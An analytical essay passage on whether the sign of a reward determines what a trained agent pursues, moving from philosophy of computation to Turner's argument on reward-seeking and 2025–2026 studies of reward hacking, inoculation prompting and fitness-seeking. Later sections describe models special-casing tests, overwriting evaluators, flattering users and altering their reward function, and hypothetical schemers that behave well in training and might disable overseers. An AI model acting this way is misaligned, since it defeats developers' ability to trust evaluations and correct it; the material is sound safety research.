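Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what a physical device computes. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) describes Mark Sprevak's example of an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are at 5 volts.

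| Inputs | Output | Reading with 5 volts as 1 | Reading with 5 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Under the first reading, the gate computes the logical function AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Under the second, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Sprevak concluded that what the gate computes depends on what its voltages represent.

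Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives a harder example, a gate with low, medium and high voltages. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium both count as 0, the gate computes AND. If medium and high both count as 1, it computes OR. High voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0 in both readings, so the difference comes from where the line between 0 and 1 is drawn, not from swapping the names.

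Shagrir notes that such a device can implement several logical structures at once, and that scientists may classify it by different structures when it does different jobs. The voltages can't determine which structure is relevant because they support all of them, so Shagrir argues that the contents of the device's states do. For example, if medium and high outputs both represent oranges while low outputs represent apples, the relevant structure is OR.

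Dewhurst replies that the table of voltages is enough to determine what the device computes, and that people add the labels "AND" and "OR" afterwards. The drawback is that two devices with slightly different voltages then perform different computations. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to the extreme, this might mean no two physical computers ever perform the same computation, and suggests relying on experts to decide which physical differences matter.

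Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to avoid this problem by ignoring the actual voltages and keeping only the pattern of differences to which a device responds. A gate that runs on water pressure can then have the same pattern as an electronic one. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, objects that this seems circular, because the pattern was meant to identify the gate's function, but one has to know that function before deciding which voltages to treat alike.

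Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, holds that a device's function within a larger mechanism determines what it computes, without appeal to what its states represent. Shagrir tests this by connecting the three-level gate to an arm. If high output moves the arm and the other two outputs leave it still, the gate seems to compute AND. But a closer look might show that medium output produces a medium movement and high output a large one. An observer must then decide whether a medium movement counts as movement, so the same ambiguity arises for the arm. Fresco proposes counting things in the environment as a computation's inputs and outputs. Shagrir doubts this always works, because a large movement might reach an ordinary apple and a medium one a small apple.

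The sign-bit example resembles Sprevak's gate because it swaps the names of physical states without changing how they are grouped. On Dewhurst's view, the two chess machines perform the same computation, and the minus signs are only part of how we describe it. On Sprevak's view, they perform different computations if one machine's numbers represent advantage and the other's represent disadvantage. Shagrir's argument gives less reason to distinguish them, because Shagrir accepts that a change of content can leave a computation unchanged if the grouping of physical states stays the same.

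### Direction as a relation

The two chess machines make the same moves and win the same games. In a learning program, relabelling reverses the signs of both the reward and the learning rule, but the same moves become more frequent. This suggests that direction depends on how a system's scores relate to its behaviour, and that neither sign determines it alone. The change in behaviour shows the direction of learning, much as heat flow shows which of two bodies is hotter.

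An observer can work out the direction of optimisation from a machine's behaviour, without reading a sign bit. Suppose training raises a machine's share of wins from 30% to 60%. Training moved it towards winning, whether its engineers call it a maximiser of advantage or a minimiser of disadvantage. If someone reverses the comparison circuit but leaves the stored scores alone, the machine will choose the moves it used to reject. Reversing the scores as well will restore the old moves.

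The direction of optimisation depends on the program, the machine's sign convention and the encoding of the scores together, so it belongs to neither the program's text nor the machine alone. Suppose an engineer copies a file of scores, bit for bit, from a machine with the usual sign convention to one with the opposite convention. On the first machine, a program that picks the move with the highest score chooses the first move, scored +3, over the second, scored −1. On the second machine, the same program reads these scores as −3 and +1 and chooses the second move, even though its text and the bits in the file are unchanged and the machine works as its makers intended. If the engineer converts the file to the new convention, the program chooses the first move again.

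A circuit that only adds and compares has no physical feature that makes a sign bit of 0 mean "positive". That meaning is a convention, and it matters only where another part of the system relies on it, such as a multiplier, a file reader or a screen that prints the score with a plus or a minus.

The relational answer is informative only if a direction found in some games predicts what the machine will do in others, as in Meehl's reply about the rat. Otherwise, "direction" would just be a name for whatever happened. The answer doesn't specify what the machine wants. A skilled player who wants to win has the same direction as a player who wants to lose but always picks the wrong move for losing, so the answer is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

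### Deciding what counts as an output

An observer must decide which physical events count as moves, and which count as the same move, before saying which moves become more frequent. A chess computer also warms the room, hums and lights its screen, and training may change all of these. The relational answer therefore seems to rely on the kind of interpretation it was meant to replace.

Swapping names causes no problem here. If an observer calls every win a loss and every loss a win, the report of the machine's progress changes, but the same king is still trapped more often. Grouping does cause a problem. Suppose training changes how often Shagrir's arm makes each movement.

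| Movement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 50% |
| Large | 40% | 30% |

In the same training run, movement rose from 60% to 80% if medium and large both count as movement, but fell from 40% to 30% if only large counts. "Towards movement" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as movement.

During training, the process that assigns rewards also groups movements. If it gives 1 for a medium or a large movement and 0 for none, it treats medium and large movements alike, and an engineer can confirm this by testing it. The physical set-up then determines the grouping, rather than an observer's preference. This holds only if the reward process is clearly separate from the rest of the system, and someone still has to identify that process.

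Dewhurst's position withstands this objection because a complete list of voltages requires no grouping, but for the same reason it gives no basis for saying that two different machines have the same direction. Piccinini's position fails for the arm unless the function of the larger mechanism determines which movements count. Fresco's works better for chess, where the rules define a win, than for cases where the surroundings can be divided in several ways. Shagrir's holds for systems whose states have definite contents. Armstrong can correctly say that the choice of grouping is a stance, but once an observer has chosen one, whether movement rose or fell is a matter of fact. Veedrac's analogy holds with the same limit, since temperature is objective only after we specify which quantity the word refers to.

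### Agents that have stopped learning

A finished chess program plays with fixed parameters, so none of its moves is becoming more frequent, and the relational answer as stated does not apply to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also concerns this case, because they treat the agent as a fixed policy.

One response is to compare the program's choices with something other than its own past. If the program wins 30% of its games against an opponent that a random player almost never beats, its choices favour winning relative to random play. But a stronger program might win 60% against the same opponent, and relative to that program, the first one's choices favour losing. During training, the earlier policy is the baseline. For a finished agent, an observer has to choose a baseline and state it.

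Using a program's training history to determine its direction would avoid that choice but create another difficulty. If an engineer typed in the same parameter values by hand, there would be two identical programs, and only the trained one would have a direction. Shagrir might tolerate this, since he already accepts that identical devices can perform different computations in different surroundings. Dewhurst, who looks only at the mechanism, would find it much harder to accept.

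An observer can also inspect the program. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has very strong cards, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call instead of folding. She may want Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the algorithm would reveal which reward Alice is pursuing, provided its variables mean what their names suggest.

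The two Alices are easier to tell apart than a planner and its negative because they would play other hands differently. If Bob looked nervous, the first would still call with her strong cards, while the second would fold. The true negative of the first Alice reads her cards correctly but wants to lose, and always takes the action that least helps her do so. She plays every hand as the first Alice does, and their algorithms could be identical, so reading them would not tell the two apart.

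Inspecting a program's internals is more useful for finding its direction than for attributing wishes to it. Many finished programs still compare stored scores before they act. An engineer can raise a trained Q-learner's estimate for button B and see whether it starts to press B. If it does, the program favours actions with higher estimates, even though it no longer learns. The same test works on both chess machines. Any given change to the stored bits has the same effect on their moves, whether the engineers describe it as raising or lowering a score.

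When a finished policy stores no scores, we can only compare its choices. The trained two-button program presses A almost every time and continues to do so if someone swaps the payouts, so it favours A rather than the higher payout.

The update-based version of the relational answer therefore fails for agents that have finished learning. A weaker version still works. It defines direction as the outcomes an agent's choices favour relative to a stated comparison, or as the effect of the agent's stored scores on its behaviour. This doesn't affect Dewhurst's account, because the mechanism is still there to describe, or Armstrong's view of preferences, which never relied on learning. Veedrac's claim that liking is real still holds for people, who like things whether or not they are learning, but it gives no way to decide the matter for a chess program.

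## What the sign leaves open about a trained agent's goals

The finished two-button program favours button A, whatever reward A gives. A more capable agent might press A because it favours something that A does, or because it expects a reward. Training with a positive sign can produce either kind of agent, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward-seeking agents. Turner's test is which one an agent chooses when it can either get the reward or achieve the task, but not both. If the task is to get pizza, a reward-seeking agent reliably chooses the reward over the pizza, whether or not it explicitly represents reward.

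Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. The robot binned the trash by recognising it and grabbing it, so training strengthens recognising and grabbing. Thoughts about the button didn't contribute, so training doesn't strengthen them. Reward strengthens thinking about reward only in an agent that already chooses actions for their reward, like a person who eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding.

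Suppose the robot becomes clever enough to learn that the button causes its updates. According to Turner, this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because its decisions so far have been about trash. It even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly would turn the robot into an agent that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. Turner suggests that people usually avoid stimulating their own reward circuits for the same reason.

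Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but it need not produce agents that seek reward. Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, training favoured moving right as much as reaching the coin. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who aim to pass on as many as possible. This doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because reward is also one of the things that training favours.

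Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, that policy would include travelling to get it. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive, since a machine that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. He does not rule out weaker, secondary motives concerned with reward, and he advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

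### A correction and a restriction

In his original essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods. In the revised text, he writes that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so shapes the agent's thinking less directly than he had first claimed.

A small network shows why the correction matters. Let the log-odds of grabbing be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is how clearly the robot sees trash and x₂ is how strongly it expects a reward. Suppose w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0, and both signals equal 1. The robot grabs with probability 0.88, entirely because it sees trash. With an advantage of +1 and a learning rate of 1, each weight then rises by its signal times 1 − 0.88, or 0.12. The expectation of reward will therefore help cause the next grab, even though it played no part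 in causing this one. If the expectation signal had been 3, its contribution to the log-odds would have risen by 1.07, nine times as much as the contribution from seeing trash.

An idle thought about reward can therefore gain influence if it occurs in the network. It may not have occurred in Turner's robot early in training. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner acknowledges in the 2022 essay not having analysed that case yet.

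In September 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without learning a model that predicts each action's results. The essay does not cover planning programs, because they already search for the actions with the highest predicted return.

### Labels on a reward function

Turner developed the idea with Quintin Pope, who made a related point in a written dialogue with Lang and Grietzer. They discuss an agent that earns reward for winning a board game. It plays alongside real people who cooperate only if it is friendly, so it can't win without being friendly. Lang remarks that training produces a friendly agent even though friendliness isn't part of the stated reward. Pope replies that the labels people assign to a reward function do not matter. Changing the reward from "win" to "win and be nice" leaves the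 reward for every game the same, because the agent already had to be nice to win, and so the updates are also the same.

Pope also denies any deep boundary between the reward function and the environment. If other players refuse to help a rude agent, their refusal shapes its training as much as a line of code that checks for rudeness would. Grietzer agrees that the two jointly determine what training reinforces, but thinks the distinction still helps researchers who want to combine different rewards with different environments.

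Pope extends the claim about sign from numbers to words. Calling a number a reward has no more effect on training than the labellers' disapproval had in OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 run. But the two board-game rewards are equivalent only while every win is a nice one. If the agent discovers that it can win by bullying, the "win" reward for doing so is 1 and the "win and be nice" reward is 0. The difference in code then affects training, though the names still don't. Lang had a similar worry about the agent itself, observing that people who gain power often lose much of their morality.

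### Two robots with the same record

Turner and Pope both describe reward as an input to an update, which is also its role in the claim about sign. The claim supports Turner's view in one respect, because the updates work whether or not a program represents reward. It does not support the further prediction that agents rarely come to seek reward, since a positive sign makes a behaviour more frequent whatever produced it.

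Suppose two robots collect trash. The first values clean rooms, and the second expects a reward for each piece it collects. Both collect 90% of the pieces they see and earn 1 for each piece collected. Because their records of actions and rewards are the same, their updates have the same sign and multiply the gradient by the same number. Their parameters still change differently, because each gradient depends on the network that produced the action. Someone then reverses the reward, so that collecting a piece earns −1 and leaving it earns 0.

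| Learning | Robot knows of the reversal | Robot that values clean rooms | Robot that expects reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Keeps collecting | Keeps collecting |
| Off | Yes | Keeps collecting | Stops at once |
| On | No | Stops gradually | Stops gradually |
| On | Yes | Stops gradually | Stops at once |

If learning is off and neither robot knows about a reversal, both behave as before, so the second robot keeps working for a reward that no longer comes. Once both know, from an announcement or because they receive past rewards as inputs, the second stops and the first carries on.

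With learning on, the first robot keeps collecting until the penalties weaken the habit. If a single parameter sets its log-odds of collecting and the learning rate is 1, its chance of collecting falls from 90% to below 50% after 14 expected updates. A reward-seeking robot that has been told about the change stops collecting before the first update. It then earns 0 every time, so plain REINFORCE doesn't change its parameters, and it will resume collecting as soon as someone restores the old reward and tells it so. If training has reduced the first robot's chance of collecting to 10%, it needs another 14 updates under the old reward to get back above 50%.

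It is also unclear what the penalties change inside the first robot. They may weaken its preference for clean rooms, or they may leave that preference intact and break the link between it and picking things up. Either change would make the robot less likely to pick things up.

The second robot also shows that reversing the signs of both the rewards and the learning rule leaves REINFORCE's training unchanged only if the rewards reach the program solely through the learning rule. If an engineer makes both reversals for a reward-seeking robot and tells it about the new rewards, it stops collecting because it now expects a penalty.

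The table assumes the first robot doesn't plan around its own training. If it could foresee the updates, it might stop collecting immediately, to keep its values until training ended. It would then behave like the second robot whenever learning was on.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

The robots are imaginary, but experimenters have trained copies of one model on the same answers, using only positive updates, and the copies developed different dispositions. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems and some tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass it only by treating that input as a special case. They counted this as a hack.

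They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time. They then removed every hack, checked the remaining answers by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that preceded them. They trained one copy of the model on these with the instruction still in the prompt, and another with the instruction deleted. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the instruction hacked less than the original model, and the copy trained without it hacked more.

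This was supervised training, which has the same form as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for every example. Training therefore made the same honest solutions more likely in both copies. The reasoning passages probably caused the difference. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Training without the instruction in the prompt teaches the model to think about tests unprompted, rather than in response to the user's request, and a model that thinks about passing tests is more likely to cheat on them.

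Turner counted the result as a success for the 2022 essay because it shows that the reasons behind a rewarded action can affect what a model learns. One commenter objected that the experiment tests a weaker claim. The model trained on the reasoning as part of the text, so each word of the reasoning received its own positive update. The result therefore does not show that training strengthens computation that never appears in the text. Training on the solutions alone would test that better, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable.

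Training on the same 146 answers with the instruction deleted made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hack less because those two already hacked often. Every model still hacked more when the instruction was deleted than when it was kept. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

Using different prompts to collect answers and to train on them can also keep a model from learning to misbehave. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that collects answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers with prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluated them and flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly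 favoured such behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups found in 2025 that an instruction can also stop a model from learning a habit in its training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits and carries them into other conversations. When the researchers began each training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish" and left that sentence out after training, the model answered in English but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

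In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish half carried the instruction about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French, even though every Spanish training answer still received a positive update.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training has less to change. This fits the softmax arithmetic, in which the update to a chosen token's logit is scaled by one minus the token's probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt, the update is multiplied by 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the update is multiplied by 0.05. The second update has the same sign as the first but is about a twentieth of the size.

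They also tested whether the instruction has to mean something to the model. They taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on these invented facts worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them. This is good evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the behaviour it leads the model to expect.

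In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against cheating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming answers that all passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. They tried four instructions that asked for this kind of code, and with two of them the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned to write working Python from the cheating examples without learning to cheat.

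In four other cases, they measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Stronger instructions were usually better inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The Qwen model was an exception. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still worked, which fits poorly with the explanation from surprise. The instructions might have raised the probability of cheating too little for it to appear in a sample, or the model might have learned to follow instructions during training. The experiment doesn't show which. Small changes of wording also mattered. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

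An inoculated model may still have the habit. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on computer code with deliberate security flaws. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. Inoculation removed this effect in the usual tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning.

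Diluting the bad examples gave a similar result. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples contained flawed code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers, it misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions, but in 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text. A model can therefore acquire a disposition that appears only in certain contexts, and tests in other contexts will miss it.

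These studies mostly used supervised training on fixed answers, and Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work. The studies still show that a positive sign and a given set of answers don't determine what a model learns. None of them tested whether a model pursues reward for its own sake.

### Why reward-seeking might emerge

Critics of Turner's essay object that it covers only model-free methods and so excludes the agents that matter most, such as people and large language models. They add that a model-free rule can train a policy that itself learns from rewards or plans to obtain them, as happens in meta-learning. This second point is a sound objection to inferring what an agent is like from the rule that trained it, because a simple rule can produce a complicated policy. But it doesn't show how often training produces a policy that would abandon the task to get the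 reward.

The behavioural selection model, which dates from December 2025, addresses that question. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, describes it as a way of predicting which patterns of thought will guide an AI system in deployment, when people put it to real use. The model asks which patterns take actions during training that cause those same patterns to survive into deployment. There are three main answers:

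- A fitness-seeker wants to survive selection, or wants something closely tied to survival, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power, and behaves well in training in order to get the chance to pursue it.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to score well, such as hard-coding answers to tests and flattering users.

The best version of each behaves identically in training, so selection on behaviour can't distinguish between them, but they would act differently in deployment. A schemer might try to disable its overseers, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any coherent plan that was new to it. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which may turn out to be the main influence on AI systems' motives, and that motives may also spread between systems as culture does between people.

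Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives reasons to expect the first type. A single goal that applies to every task gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit does. A schemer has such a goal too, but it must also reason that behaving well now leads to power later. That reasoning step may disappear if training never uses it, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

Wanting reward is only one form of fitness-seeking. A system might want the highest return for its current action, with no concern for the rest of the run, or it might want to be the system that people deploy, even if that meant getting less reward. These aims can favour different behaviour under PPO, because clipping gives very high returns little extra reinforcement. A pattern that tried to maximise its own future influence could therefore outlast one that took risks for such returns.

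Turner's argument depends on which thoughts come first, whereas the behavioural selection model mainly compares the finished candidates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* supports Turner's emphasis on order. In these models, strategies that a system happens to try early get further ahead, so the final solution can depend heavily on where training began. But the same effect favours reward-seeking if a language model already reasons about reward when reinforcement learning starts.

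*Physics of RL* (2026) combines the starting point with selection in a mathematical model. The model divides runs into those in which the system reasons about reward and those in which it simply does the task. Training then shifts the proportions according to how well each approach scores. The simplest version is the two-button program with each button replaced by an approach. For example, if 1% of runs initially involve reasoning about reward, and these succeed 80% of the time compared with 60% for the others, they make up half of all runs after about 540 expected updates. This assumes a learning rate of 1 and a constant gap between the success rates.

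In practice the gap closes as the direct approach improves, so reasoning about reward has to spread before its advantage disappears. Whether it does depends partly on how varied the training tasks are. If 540 updates are spread evenly over 50 tasks and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, every update can strengthen that habit, while a skill specific to one task gets only about 11 rounds of practice. The full model allows each approach its own learning speed and partial transfer of skills. Its main prediction is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out very rare.

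The prediction assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. Commenters pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely without involving reward-seeking, and that reasoning about reward may divert effort from the task. In the model, a system also counts as reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about reward and acts accordingly, whereas Turner uses a different test. A system could reason about what a grader will reward to understand the task, and still prefer the finished task to the score.

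Turner replied to critics in December 2025 that most reports of "reward hacking" describe specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. The 2022 essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself. Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because a system could pursue reward without tampering with the code that assigns it. Turner acknowledged that nobody has a reliable test for this less obvious kind of reward-seeking.

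Turner also withdrew the essay's argument that an agent's main goals form before it has learned what reward is. Language models learn about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, partly because models are trained on text saying that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to imitate that description. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward-seeking agent by itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is less reassuring about current systems, arguing that their misbehaviour remains somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

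### Observations that would separate the views

More examples of models cheating on tests would not show whether Turner or the critics are right, because a reward-seeking agent, a schemer and a kludge would all cheat if training had favoured cheating. A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous, since "this will get a high reward" may be a loose way of saying "this will do the job well".

A better test offers a choice between reward and the task. Turner has said the prediction would be refuted if a system chose more reward over completing the task, when it could not have both, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. It would have to learn this behaviour from ordinary training, without instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward.

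Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A system whose only goal is its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it predicts that the developers will then not deploy it. A system that aims to be deployed would refuse. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and training against the results may teach it to distrust the developers.

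Another test uses the reversed reward from the two-robot case and requires no offer of control. Developers would stop all learning, announce that a fault had reversed the reward, and check whether the behaviour changed. They should also say that users still want the original task done, because otherwise an obedient system might treat the new reward as an instruction and look like a reward-seeking one.

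| Test | System that values the task | Reward-seeking system | System that wants to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible offer of reward without the task | Declines | Accepts | Declines if accepting would prevent deployment |
| Announced reversal, learning off | Carries on with the task | Changes its behaviour | Does whatever it expects developers to approve |
| Announced reversal, learning on | Carries on until the updates change it | Changes at once | Changes at once if that helps it survive selection |

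The first two tests distinguish a system that seeks reward from one whose goal is the task itself, but a system whose goal is to be deployed could pass both. A kludge might produce different results in different settings. Given the results on conditional misalignment, developers would need to repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the training data.

Training experiments could test the theories behind these predictions. *Physics of RL* proposes giving a language model a small initial tendency to reason about reward, then training it on single tasks and later on larger and larger collections of tasks. If the initial tendency needed for reward-seeking to take over did not shrink as the collection grew, the main prediction of the paper's model would be wrong. If it did shrink, developers could not rely on Turner's prediction for systems trained on thousands of different tasks, unless those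 systems still chose the task when doing something else would earn the reward.
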